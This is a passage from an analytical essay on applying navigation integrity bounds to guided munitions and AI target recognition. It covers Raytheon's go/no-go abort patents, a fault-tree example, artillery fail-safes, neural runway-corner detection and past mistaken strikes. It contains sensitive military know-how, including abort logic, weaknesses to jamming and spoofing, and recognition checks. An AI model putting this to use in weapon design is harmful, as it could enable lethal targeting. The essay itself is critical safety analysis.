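| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 m | 110 m |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 33 m | 123 m |
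| 0.99999 | 1 in 100,000 | 65 m | 155 m |

With the hospital at 150 metres, this weapon qualifies at the first two levels and narrowly fails at the third. A smaller warhead with a reach of 80 metres would qualify at all three with the same guidance. A commander can often choose a less damaging weapon, whereas an airline can't make an obstacle less vulnerable.

The menu is an illustration, not test data, but its bounds widen realistically. If misses followed a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, a weapon with a bound of 20 metres at 0.999 would need a bound of only 26 metres at 0.99999. The inventors' figure of 65 metres makes sense only if something other than ordinary scatter causes the rare large misses, such as a jammed fin or a bad satellite signal.

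Two options in the design weaken the link between the alert limit and the hospital. If nobody supplies an alert limit, the weapon uses its own integrity bound, so it aborts when it performs worse than its designers expected, regardless of what stands nearby. Operators may also be able to loosen the required integrity level in flight, for example from 0.9999 to 0.999. That allows ten times as many strays, and operators could be tempted to do it when a weapon is about to abort. In aviation, a crew cannot relax the integrity requirement halfway down an approach.

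### Continue, wait or abort

Between release and impact, Raytheon's weapon checks that its guidance is working, that its fins move it as the guidance commands, that it is near its planned path and that the predicted impact area lies within the required zone. If it has lost GPS, it also checks whether it is close enough to the target for its inertial sensors to guide it the rest of the way.

If the tests succeed, the weapon continues. If one fails, the weapon waits and tests again, and it aborts only if a test fails at the last point where it still can.

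Suppose a glide bomb's inertial sensors have an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, and its alert limit leaves 20 metres for drift. If it loses GPS 40 seconds before impact, it will drift about 8 metres and can continue. If it loses GPS two minutes before impact, it would drift 72 metres, which is more than the limit allows. But the signal may return, so the bomb can keep flying towards the target as long as its inertial sensors alone can still guide it to a safe place to come down. If the signal hasn't returned by the last point from which it can reach that place, it aborts.

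How late a weapon can abort depends on the method. Steering to a safe area requires enough height and speed to get there. Self-destruction has to happen high enough for air resistance to slow the fragments before they reach the ground. A weapon designed to explode in the air can abort later, by falling to the ground without exploding. The inventors prefer weapons that can disarm themselves, since a bomb with broken guidance can't reliably steer to a safe area. If the warhead is not armed yet, the weapon can abort by leaving it unarmed.

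US policy now requires a weapon that cannot stay within its constraints to terminate the engagement or consult its operator. After release, Raytheon's design provides only for termination. A version that runs the tests on the aircraft or ship would block the release and then notify the operator, though that operator may be an automated system. Another patent in the family, also titled *Munition with integrity gated go/no-go decision*, claims the pre-release check as a separate invention.

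A designer must also choose what happens when evidence is missing. A weapon can proceed unless a test finds a fault, or stop unless the tests confirm that it is safe to proceed. The inventors chose to stop by default, as aviation does. But they set no allowance for false aborts comparable to aviation's continuity budget, so they give no figure for how often healthy weapons would abort or how much enemy jamming could raise that rate.

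### Shells that refuse to explode

There is no public record of anyone building the full design, with its menu of bounds and calculated integrity levels, but at least two American artillery systems have included a simpler version of the abort decision.

Excalibur is a satellite-guided shell that Raytheon developed with BAE Systems Bofors. *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), described the shell's fail-safe behaviour while it was still in development. If jamming near the target cuts off GPS late in the flight, the shell continues on inertial guidance. If jamming prevents it from ever acquiring GPS, it follows an unguided path and does not detonate on impact. Gunners therefore aim so that the unguided path ends where a discarded shell should do little harm.

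A test in late 2004 covered part of this arrangement. The contractor fired three shells, according to DOT&E's *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectiles*. Two landed within seven metres of the target. The third failed to acquire GPS and flew to the fail-safe area the testers had chosen beforehand.

The Precision Guidance Kit, a fuze that turns an ordinary 155-millimetre shell into a guided one, is closer to the patents because it compares the predicted miss with a set distance. About five seconds before impact, the fuze predicts where the shell will land. According to the U.S. Army, it arms the shell only if the predicted miss is within 150 metres, and otherwise the shell lands without exploding. The Army sent the fuzes to troops in Afghanistan, where it expected infantry to call for artillery more often if they feared stray shells less.

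The 150 metres serve as an alert limit, but according to the Army the limit is the same whether friendly soldiers are 200 metres or two kilometres from the target. The Army gives a CEP of less than 50 metres. If the CEP were exactly 50 metres and misses were normally distributed, about 1 in 500 working shells would fall outside the limit and fail to explode. That would be a small drawback, although each failure would leave an unexploded shell of more than 40 kilograms on the ground.

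Neither system has a published integrity level. Excalibur's published rule depends on whether the shell has acquired a signal, so a convincing false signal could satisfy it. The guidance kit steers by satellite position, and spoofing would also defeat its check if the check predicts the miss from that position. No public document connects either fail-safe to the 2003 patents. Raytheon's role in Excalibur makes a connection plausible, but fuze designers had their own reasons to prevent a lost shell from exploding.

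### Working down the fault tree

McKendree and colleagues calculate their integrity bound with a fault tree. Like aviation engineers, they start with the allowed rate of the worst outcome and divide it among its causes. Their example allows a weapon to engage a protected site once in 1,000 uses.

| Node | Failure | Causes | Allowed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The weapon engages a protected site | A, B or C | 1 in 1,000 |
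| A | The plan for the engagement fails | D or E | 1 in 3,000 |
| B | The weapon engages outside the alert limit | F and G together | 1 in 3,000 |
| C | The weapon stays inside the limit, but its effects reach too far | Lowest node | 1 in 3,000 |
| D | The release goes wrong | Lowest node | 1 in 9,000 |
| E | The permitted zone contains a protected site | H or I | 1 in 4,500 |
| F | The go/no-go check fails | Lowest node | 1 in 55 |
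| G | The weapon heads outside the alert limit | J, K or L | 1 in 55 |
| H | The map shows a site in the wrong place | Lowest node | 1 in 9,000 |
| I | The reported location is wrong, or the target has moved | Lowest node | 1 in 9,000 |
| J | The steering fails | Lowest node | 1 in 330 |
| K | The guidance system makes an error | Lowest node | 1 in 165 |
| L | A sensor makes an error | Lowest node | 1 in 110 |

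When any one of several causes is enough, their rates must add up to the rate allowed for the node above them. The inventors treat A, B and C as equally easy to prevent, so each gets a third of the total. Node B needs two failures at once, with the weapon heading for the wrong place and the check missing it. For such a pair, the inventors take the logarithm of the allowed rate, split it between the two causes and convert back. An equal split gives each cause the square root of the allowed rate, so 1 in 3,000 for the pair becomes about 1 in 55 for each cause.

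Each lowest node must then have an error size in metres that the real error exceeds no more often than the node's allowed rate. McKendree and colleagues give node C an illustrative size of 30 metres and node K one of 10 metres. In the simplest version, they add the sizes at all eight lowest nodes and use the total, 60 metres, as the integrity bound. This is pessimistic, because the errors will rarely all be large and in the same direction. A more elaborate version combines the errors' full probability curves by convolution to get the distribution of their sum. This gives a tighter bound, but only if the errors are independent.

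When a failure rate is so low that testing would take too long, the inventors allow a model of the failure with a safety margin, much as navigation engineers use overbounding. Choosing a size for node F is harder because the go/no-go check either stops a stray weapon or doesn't, so its failure has no length of its own.

The published text also contains errors. Raytheon describes an integrity level of 0.999 as a one per cent chance of engaging outside the zone, but the chance is 0.1 per cent. The bounding patent has the correct figure, 1 in 1,000, but in one place it misprints node K's rate as 0.0607 instead of 0.00607. A designer who copied either error would allow ten times too many failures.

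The inventors also divide the rates inconsistently. They assume release failures (D) are twice as hard to avoid as zone failures (E), and give D half of E's rate. But they assume guidance errors (K) are twice as hard to avoid as steering errors (J), and give K double J's rate. The second approach makes more sense, since it allows a higher rate for the failures that are hardest to prevent. If they had used the first approach throughout, the sensor engineers would have had to keep errors below about 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 110, which is much harder, and the total at the top would have been the same.

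### When the check fails with the guidance

Splitting node B's failure rate of 1 in 3,000 into two rates of 1 in 55 makes the weapon much easier to test. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate of 1 in 3,000 takes about 9,000 trials without a failure, while showing 1 in 55 takes about 165. A programme could test the guidance and the check separately and multiply their failure rates, but only if the two fail independently.

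The correct calculation uses the chance that the check fails given that the weapon is already going astray. Let c be the share of strays whose cause also blinds the check. Then

P(B) = P(G) × [c + (1 − c) × P(F)]

where P(F) is the chance that the check fails for reasons of its own. If one stray in ten also blinds the check, those strays alone occur in 1/55 × 1/10, or 1 in 550 uses. That is nearly twice the allowance for the entire tree. Including the strays that the check misses for other reasons brings node B to about 1 in 470.

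| Share of strays that also blind the check | Node B | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,960 | 1 in 850 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 470 | 1 in 360 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 108 | 1 in 101 |
| All | 1 in 55 | 1 in 53 |

Even if every other failure in the tree were impossible, a share of about 1 in 27 would use up the whole allowance.

One in ten is plausible. By the inventors' own rates, guidance errors cause a third of all strays, so the figure would be reached if three in ten of those errors also made the check fail. The check might fail for reasons such as loss of the guidance signal, changes in the atmosphere and multipath, in which signals bounce off nearby surfaces before reaching the receiver. The inventors also list multipath and atmospheric delay as causes of GPS errors, so the two probabilities being multiplied share some causes. In some versions of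 the weapon, the check also uses data from the guidance system. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for a stuck fin, because a working GPS receiver would show the bomb leaving its path.

Improving the check does little to solve the problem. With a share of one in ten, strays would have to become more than six times rarer, about 1 in 350, to bring node B back to 1 in 3,000. Even if the check never failed independently, strays would have to be as rare as 1 in 300. Giving the check its own sensors, which Raytheon includes as an option, would be more useful.

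Flight tests can't easily measure the share. To show that the check misses no more than 1 stray in 55, testers would need to see it catch 165 strays without a miss. At one stray every 55 flights, that would take about 9,000 flights, as many as testing node B directly. Testers could avoid most of those flights by causing faults on purpose, but this would cover only the kinds of fault they had thought of.

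The formula also applies if one neural network picks targets and another checks it. If the two have the same error rate, c is the correlation between their errors. Bugaud's figure of 0.53 is close to the row in which half of all strays blind the check.

### No branch for the wrong target

None of the tree's thirteen nodes covers a misidentified aim-point. Nodes H and I come closest, but both concern location. The inventors explain H as a map that puts a site in the wrong place, and I as a bad location report or a target that has moved. The tree is based on the assumption that the object at the aim-point is a legitimate target, because the target is chosen in a separate step before the weapon is assigned.

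A bomb can therefore pass every check and still destroy a hospital that somebody mistook for a headquarters. In May 1999 American satellite-guided bombs hit the building they were aimed at in Belgrade, but it was the Chinese embassy, which intelligence officers had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. Part of that mistake might count under node I, since the real agency was a few hundred metres away. But node I doesn't apply if soldiers report the correct location of a bus and call it a missile launcher.

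The inventors knew that recognition could fail. They mention that decoys may confuse seeker-guided munitions, which home in on an image of the target, and they intended their method to cover such weapons. In 2003 it was reasonable to leave target identification to people. In 2004 DOT&E called technology for telling individual targets apart unproven, and the Army was planning a later version of Excalibur that would select individual vehicles by their characteristics. Recognition software now does some target identification in Ukraine, so the method's lack of an identity check matters more.

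A node for mistaken identity would be easy to add to the tree, but it would probably dominate the total. If people or software chose the wrong object once in 100 engagements, the rate at the top of the tree would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90, and better steering or maps would hardly change it. The node would also need an error size in metres for the integrity bound, but a bomb that hits the centre of the wrong vehicle has missed its aim-point by zero metres, so the bound would stay the same.

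## Error bounds for camera systems that learn

Engineers have computed protection levels for positions estimated with the help of a neural network. The most complete work concerns aircraft that land using cameras. This work is a useful test of the navigation method because a trained network supplies the measurements, but the error that matters is still a distance in metres.

A camera can show where an aircraft is if the image contains points with known coordinates, such as the corners of a runway. Where each corner appears in the image depends on the aircraft's position and attitude (how it is tilted and turned). Together these make up the pose, which has six unknowns.

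### Bounds before the runway studies

Chengyao Li and Steven Waslander took an early step in 2019 with *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*. Their software matched small features in a drone's stereo images to a stored map, using hand-designed rules instead of a neural network. Wrong matches are much more common than satellite faults, often exceeding 10 per cent of all matches. The software therefore discarded the worst-fitting features until the rest passed a chi-square test, then computed a protection level on the assumption that at most one bad feature remained.

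The method was tested on recordings of five drone flights in a machine hall, where a laser tracker supplied the true position. Along one axis, the error stayed within the protection level in about 95 per cent of frames on four flights and 85 per cent on the other. The usual bound in robotics, three standard deviations, should hold 99.7 per cent of the time but held in only 22 to 54 per cent of frames. Both bounds performed better when the measurements were assumed to be noisier. The worst flight probably suffered from errors in the map, which comparing features with one another cannot reveal if the map misplaces them all in the same way.

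*Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) uses a neural network to compare a street image with a laser-scanned map. The network estimates how far the car is from its assumed position and how uncertain that estimate is. Gupta and Gao ran it from 24 assumed positions close together and treated disagreement among the estimates as extra uncertainty. On real images from Karlsruhe, with an allowed risk of 1 in 100, the bounds failed about 1 per cent of the time. With only the network's own uncertainty estimate, the horizontal bounds failed 5 per cent of the time.

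Gupta and Gao's method did not work reliably when they set the allowed risk below 1 in 100. Either the failure rate did not fall to match, or the bounds and false alarms grew sharply. Even at 1 in 100, the false alarm rate ranged from 14 per cent for height to 47 per cent for sideways position. The allowed risk for an LPV-200 approach is 50,000 times lower than 1 in 100. The method has no list of faults, so the bound depends on the network having learned how often it makes rare mistakes.

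The framework proposed in *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (Zhu, Meurer and Günther, 2022) excludes networks that estimate a pose directly from an image, because the integrity of such outputs is very hard to validate. In this framework, a network that only picks out features belongs to the feature-based approach, since ordinary geometry then computes the pose. The runway studies divide the work the same way.

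### A network that finds runway corners

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to locate the four corners of a runway. For each corner, the network produces a coarse heat map of possible positions and takes their weighted average, which can fall between pixels. It also predicts a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate.

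The network learns these standard deviations from the penalty it receives in training. For one coordinate with error e and predicted standard deviation σ, the usual penalty of this kind is

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

A small σ makes the first term large if the corner is in the wrong place, and a large σ makes the second term large wherever the corner is. On average, the penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error for that kind of image.

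The images came from LARD, a public dataset of runway approaches that consists mostly of synthetic views from Google Earth. Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation, each with the true corners marked. They cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway, a step that would otherwise require a separate detector to find the runway first. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and all the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small and would have matched the validation errors if raised by about 20 per cent.

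These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Valentin and colleagues appear to have split the images randomly between training and validation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the same dataset but kept all images of each runway in one group. They explain that images of the same runway are so similar that a random split leaks information from training into validation.

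A solver then finds the pose from which the known corners would appear closest to the predicted pixels, giving less weight to uncertain corners. It projects the corners back into the image from that pose and measures the residuals. Four corners give eight coordinates for six unknowns, so the chi-square test has two degrees of freedom. On ordinary validation images, the sum of squared residuals closely followed the expected distribution.

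Valentin and colleagues tested the check on what they call a common failure mode, in which the network puts the far end of the runway too close. They simulated this by moving the far end 184 metres in every validation image. No pose fits a runway of the wrong length, and the residuals of the altered images were clearly separate from those of the originals. The test shows that the check can catch one large fault of a known kind, but not how often the network makes such mistakes or how well the check would catch smaller ones.

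The printed algorithm mistakenly rejects an image when the chi-square density is high, so anyone who copied it would discard the best fits. The accompanying text gives the correct rule, which is to reject an image when the sum of squares is too large.

### From a check to a protection level

Bruvik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, added a protection level to this check in 2026. In their model, nominal errors follow the normal distribution the network predicts, and a misidentified corner is a typical fault.

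With four corners, the bound can cover only one faulty corner. One fault leaves three healthy corners with six coordinates, just enough to solve for the six unknowns of the pose. Two faults leave only four coordinates, which are too few to determine a pose, so the bound becomes infinite. Even with one fault, the system cannot tell which corner is wrong, just as a receiver with five satellites cannot identify the faulty one.

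The bound for each direction of movement or rotation has two parts:

PL = g · λ + k · σ

The first part covers a hidden fault, where g is the steepest slope, as in older forms of RAIM, and λ is the largest residual effect that the check could miss with the allowed probability. The second part covers nominal noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the pose in that direction. A corner's error, unlike a satellite's distance error, can be both horizontal and vertical, so the calculation must also find the worst direction.

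Bruvik and colleagues allow an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same probability of a false alert. They allocate half the integrity risk to nominal noise, which makes k about 4.6. The other half has to cover four possible single-corner faults, each with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, so the check may miss about 1 fault in 80, and λ is about 7.

They then simulated a camera approaching a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with noise of one pixel in every coordinate.

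| Distance to runway | Points | Source of attitude | Along-track bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 corners | Same image | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 corners | Another sensor | Below 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 corners | Same image | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 points | Same image | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 points | Same image | Below 26 m |

The along-track bound, which limits the error in distance to the runway, is by far the largest because distance to a runway straight ahead is hard to measure from a camera image. At 2 kilometres, the near end of the simulated runway is about 180 pixels wide. Flying 11 metres closer widens it by one pixel, while moving 11 metres sideways shifts it by about 40. A change in distance also looks much like a change in pitch, the nose-up or nose-down angle, so the solver can't easily separate them.

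At the same distance, the cross-track and height bounds are between 24 and 52 metres. Supplying the attitude from another source, such as inertial sensors, shrinks them about tenfold, to roughly 2.5 metres cross-track and 6 metres in height, and shrinks the along-track bound about fivefold. But the calculation treats the supplied attitude as exact. At 2 kilometres, a pitch error of 0.1 degrees causes a height error of about 3.5 metres, more than half the height bound, so the attitude would need its own integrity bound.

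Extra points along the runway edges help even more. In simulation, going from 4 points to 30 improves the bound more than fifteenfold, mostly because four corners leave so few surplus measurements. The theoretical scaling for large numbers of points would give only a three- to fivefold improvement, since the noise part of the bound falls with the square root of the number of points and the fault part falls slightly faster. With at least five points, the bound can also cover two simultaneous faults.

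With only four corners, the error bound far exceeds the 40-metre horizontal alert limit for LPV-200. Using thirty points brings the along-track bound within that limit at 1 kilometre, but at an integrity risk 50 times higher than the landing requirement allows.

### An assumed fault rate

Bruvik and colleagues state that no calibrated fault model exists for a neural network's corner predictions, whereas satellite fault rates come from years of monitoring. They assume a prior of 1 in 10,000, which they leave to later work to measure, and they assume that corners fail independently. The next table keeps the independence assumption and varies the prior to show how much of the allowed risk goes to combinations of failures that four corners cannot cover.

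| Fault prior for each corner | Chance of two or more faulty corners | Share of the allowed 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 100 million | 0.6 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 1 million | 60 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 5.9 in 10,000 | 59 times the whole allowance |

With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the bound would grow by no more than about 15 per cent. There would be no finite bound for priors above about 1 in 775, such as 1 in 100. If the allowed risk is 2 in 10 million, as for LPV-200, that limit drops to about 1 in 5,500. The assumed prior therefore has to be right to within a factor of two for four corners to support a real landing requirement.

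The assumption that corner errors are independent is the weaker one. When the network misplaces the far end of the runway, a mistake Valentin and colleagues call common, it gets two corners wrong at once. If errors were independent, the chance of any two corners failing together would be 6 in 100 million. The residual check caught the 184-metre version of this mistake, but other pairs of errors can match a false pose exactly and leave no residual. Using more points does not necessarily solve this. If the network mistakes a line on the shoulder for the runway edge, every point on that edge moves with it, so a bound that covers two faults would not hold if the edge had fifteen points.

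Dario and colleagues give some idea of how often runway software makes errors on unfamiliar runways. They trained a small detector on 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. In about 20 per cent of the images, it missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough. This figure is not a rate of corner faults, because the matching rule was strict, some images lay outside the conditions the detector was meant for, and a missed runway makes the system unavailable without misleading anyone. But the assumed prior implies a faulty corner in only 1 image in 2,500, and nobody has yet shown a rate that low.

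Collecting the evidence would be hard. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) expanded the dataset to about 110,000 images from 260 major airports, which have close to 980 runways. If faults depend mainly on the runway, because of worn paint for example, those images count as only about 980 trials. Finding no faults on any of the runways would support a prior of about 1 in 650 per runway, by the formula GPS analysts use and with their one extra fault included.

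### Noise in a simulation

The simulated noise is normally distributed and independent from one coordinate to the next. Valentin and colleagues defend the normal distribution because many small causes add up to it and because their predicted uncertainties matched the validation errors. Those errors came from about 10,000 coordinates, which is enough to check common errors but too few to check the ones that set the noise part of the protection level, which should occur 5 times in a million. Satellite engineers have far longer records and still do not trust the normal distribution for errors that rare. Li, Yan and colleagues are still working on tighter ways to bound errors with heavy tails in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026).

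Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check weakens as the pixel errors become more correlated and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated, just as RAIM fails when satellite errors agree. Their assumption of one pixel of noise may also be too low. Their network works on a small crop, and if the runway is too big to fit, the software first halves the resolution one or more times. One pixel in the crop can then equal two or more in the original image, and doubling the noise doubles the protection level.

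Conformal prediction does not require errors to follow a normal distribution, or any other particular distribution. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied it to the box that a detector draws around a runway. They measured how far each side of the box fell short of the true runway on a set of calibration images, then enlarged new boxes by a margin that would have covered nearly all of those shortfalls. The guarantee holds provided that new images resemble the calibration images as closely as the calibration images resemble one another. A change of weather or country can break that condition. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 divided among four sides, the method would need about 400,000 calibration examples. The resulting bound would apply only to the box in the image, not to the aircraft's position.

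Bruvik and colleagues have not yet tested their protection levels on real images, but they plan to do so with LARD. Their results so far show how the bound behaves if its assumptions hold.

### What a runway supplies

The method works on runways because they meet several conditions that most camera targets do not. The object in view is known in advance, and its corners have surveyed positions. Because its shape is rigid, the corners' eight image coordinates depend on only six unknowns, so an error in one coordinate tends to conflict with the others. The resulting error is a distance, which engineers can compare with an alert limit.

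Without that geometry, monitoring is much weaker. Dario and colleagues fitted their detector with three monitors. One checked that the aircraft was within the expected approach path, one flagged images with unusual brightness or texture, and one flagged unusual activity inside the network. Together they caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 39 per cent of the images the detector had handled correctly. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still about 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without monitors. None of the three could give an error bound in metres.

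The survey also has to be accurate. Bougacha and colleagues compared an open database of the world's runway corners with satellite images and flight simulators, and found that it was usually off by a few metres, partly because the images themselves were out of place. If all four recorded corners are 3 metres too far east, the computed position will be too, and the error will leave no residual. An error of 3 metres is small against a 40-metre alert limit, but it is larger than the 2.5-metre cross-track bound.

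A weapon could use the same method to find its position from the surveyed corners of a bridge or building, which would help if an opponent were jamming or spoofing satellite signals. It could also bound the error in its aim at a fixed target with surveyed corners. A truck has no surveyed position, but if its dimensions were known, the geometry could still bound the error in its estimated distance and direction from the camera. To use the right dimensions, the weapon would first have to identify the type of truck.

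The network can also mistake one runway for another. If it picks out the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, those corners will be consistent with one another, so the residuals will be small and the protection level will be as tight as before, but the computed position will be wrong by the distance between the two runways. The original LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

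## Recognising a target: whether a wrong identity can be bounded

Confusing two runways at least produces an error in metres, but a weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may know the object's position exactly. To apply the navigation method to that mistake, a designer would have to defend four claims:

1. A wrong identity has a size, as a position error does.
2. Planners can say beforehand how large an error they will tolerate.
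3. The weapon has surplus measurements, so a wrong answer conflicts with some of them.
4. Engineers can list the ways recognition fails and give each a prior probability.

Each claim is partly true of recognition.

### The size of a mistake

One could argue that the size of an identification error hardly matters, because integrity risk is the probability of an event, and "the weapon attacks something outside the permitted class without an alert" is such an event. A designer who wants degrees of error can rank the confusions by the harm they do. Mistaking one model of enemy tank for another usually does no harm, while mistaking an ambulance for a tank is a disaster.

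But engineers lose a lot of evidence when errors can't be measured on a scale. Satellite errors of a metre or two happen constantly, and overbounding uses years of them to estimate how often much larger errors occur. A yes-or-no identification has no small errors to use in this way. If a recogniser has been right 3,000 times in a row, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about 1 in 1,000, but the record doesn't show how close any of those answers came to being wrong.

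A classifier's scores partly fill this gap, since an image that scores 0.51 for "tank" looks like a borderline case. But a high score is not reliable when the object is unlike the training data.

Position errors can also average out. If two equally good estimates are 10 metres apart, the midpoint is usually a better guess than either. Conflicting identifications, such as a bus and a missile launcher, cannot be averaged in this way.

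### A limit on what the weapon may confuse

The alert limit has a fairly natural counterpart. Planners list the classes that the weapon may attack, and the weapon lists the classes that the object could be. It continues only if every class on its own list is also on the planners' list. If the object could be a tank or a self-propelled gun, and both are permitted, the weapon can continue without knowing which it is. If the object could be a tank or a lorry, and lorries are not permitted, the weapon halts.

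Armed forces already set limits of this kind for location. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study by Sari (2026), describes NATO standards that set requirements for detection systems' location error and minimum object size before any particular target is in view.

An object's class often doesn't settle whether a weapon may attack it. A lorry is a military objective when it is full of shells, but not when it is taking flour to a village bakery. A tank may be a wreck, or friendly forces may have captured it. The list works best for objects with almost no civilian use, such as air-defence radars. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons mainly against targets like enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

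### What surplus measurements can check

A vehicle of a known type has many features that can be measured, including its length, height, wheel spacing, engine heat and radar reflection. These have to agree with one another, much as the corners of a runway do. A bus with a length of pipe on its roof might pass for a launcher in one image, but its wheel spacing and radar reflection would probably not match a launcher's.

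The check is weaker than in navigation because nobody can derive a tank's appearance from first principles. The matrix G follows from geometry, so a receiver can calculate the expected distance to each satellite from any given place. A recogniser learns from examples which images to label "tank". If the examples include no snow camouflage, the recogniser may misidentify a tank camouflaged for snow, and a monitor trained on the same examples may fail to detect the error.

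A good decoy copies the features that the sensors measure. Every measurement then fits the wrong answer, as it does with the error Gδ.

Some facts about a target can't be measured from the air. When the American diplomat Thomas Pickering explained the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to the Chinese government in June 1999, he said satellite images had shown no flags, seals or other markings on the building. It looked like an office building, as would the arms agency the planners meant to hit.

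### Matching a post to a map

Engineers have bounded the risk of one kind of identity error. A robot or car with a laser scanner can find its position from mapped landmarks such as lamp posts, but it first has to identify which post it has detected. If it picks the wrong one, it computes a wrong position from a correct distance measurement. Mathieu Joerger and colleagues derived a bound on this risk in 2016, and Bruvik and colleagues list that work among the earlier extensions of integrity monitoring beyond satellites.

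A simplified version with two posts shows how it works. The scanner estimates where the post is and picks the nearest post on the map. If the posts are a distance D apart, and the estimate has a standard deviation σ along the line between them, the scanner picks the wrong post when noise moves the estimate more than halfway towards it:

P(wrong match) = Q(D/2σ)

When σ is 0.5 metres, posts 5 metres apart give a wrong match about once in 3.5 million attempts. The rate rises to about one in 740 at 3 metres and one in 44 at 2 metres. The designer can add this probability to the integrity risk, on the pessimistic assumption that every wrong match is dangerous.

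The calculation turns a question of identity into one of distance, and a weapon designer could try the same approach with measured features. Suppose an enemy tank is 7 metres long, the only other vehicle in the area is a 9-metre lorry, and the weapon's length measurements have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The weapon would then mistake one for the other about once in 2,300 attempts.

Real traffic includes lorries and buses of many lengths, some of them 7 metres. For those, D is zero and the measurement is no better than chance. Adding height and wheel spacing would separate more of them, but the bound would still cover only vehicles on the list, and most vehicles on a road through a war zone are not on any such list. A scanner has a similar problem with a parked van that isn't on its map. It can reject the van if it is too far from every mapped post, but not if it is near one.

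### Faults that start before the weapon's sensors

A list of recognition faults would probably begin with fog, half-hidden vehicles, decoys and classes missing from the training data. Test flights could provide prior probabilities for some of these. But three well-documented strikes went wrong because people had supplied faulty information, not because the weapon's navigation failed.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese journalists, is the best-known case of a misidentified target. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, explained the error to a House committee in July 1999. Intelligence officers had the street address of the arms agency they meant to hit but not its coordinates, so they estimated its location from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. That technique was far too crude for aiming bombs. The databases that should have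 shown an embassy at the chosen spot still had it at its former address, and no reviewer caught either mistake. The target review failed as an independent check because it depended on these out-of-date databases.

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, used a handheld GPS device to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position for a B-52 bomber. According to Vernon Loeb's account in the *Washington Post* the following March, the battery then died. The controller replaced it without realising that the device would restart by displaying its own position, and passed those coordinates to the crew. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. A protection level would have given no warning, because the coordinates were accurate, although they were the controller's and not the target's. A basic halt trigger could have prevented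 the strike by refusing any target within the bomb's lethal radius of the person requesting it, but the bomb or its crew would need to know where that person was.

The most recent of the three strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials say more than 175 people died. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, so the public explanation rests on press reports that cite officials and unnamed sources.

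Those reports mostly agree. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributed the strike to an American "targeting error" in March. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reports that the military believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and that gaps in the Pentagon's targeting database appear to have contributed directly to the mistake. Stewart and Ali add that the school was next to a Guard compound. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, although an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible.

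O'Connor mentions reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence. The warnings concerned old data in the targeting database, according to CNN reporting that Sgourdou (2026) summarised for HuffPost Greece. If that is right, the database flagged the problem and the strike went ahead anyway. A halt trigger would have to stop the attack until someone resolved the warning.

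The public does not know how much AI contributed. The military's Maven software helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If 1 in 1,000 entries on the target list had been wrong, planners should have expected one mistaken strike on the first day and 13 by the end of the month.

These strikes show that a bound on the recogniser alone would leave out some of the worst faults. They don't prove that recognition errors are impossible to bound, because none of them involved recognition software naming the wrong class. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* came closer to a pure recognition error in July 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's radar tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew took it for an attacking fighter. Investigators found that the ship's systems had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members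 reported it descending. That surplus measurement contradicted the crew's identification, but nobody acted on it.

Estimating the prior probability of these faults requires investigating them. CNN reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, and that only a handful of officers could see what the service members involved had said in interviews. A US official replied that a separate independent investigation was meant to replace the review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one may check the answer afterwards. Outsiders can't check the count of mistaken strikes as they can the count of GPS faults.

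### How aviation protects its databases

An aircraft's protection level doesn't cover errors in its maps either, so aviation regulators set separate requirements for the data.

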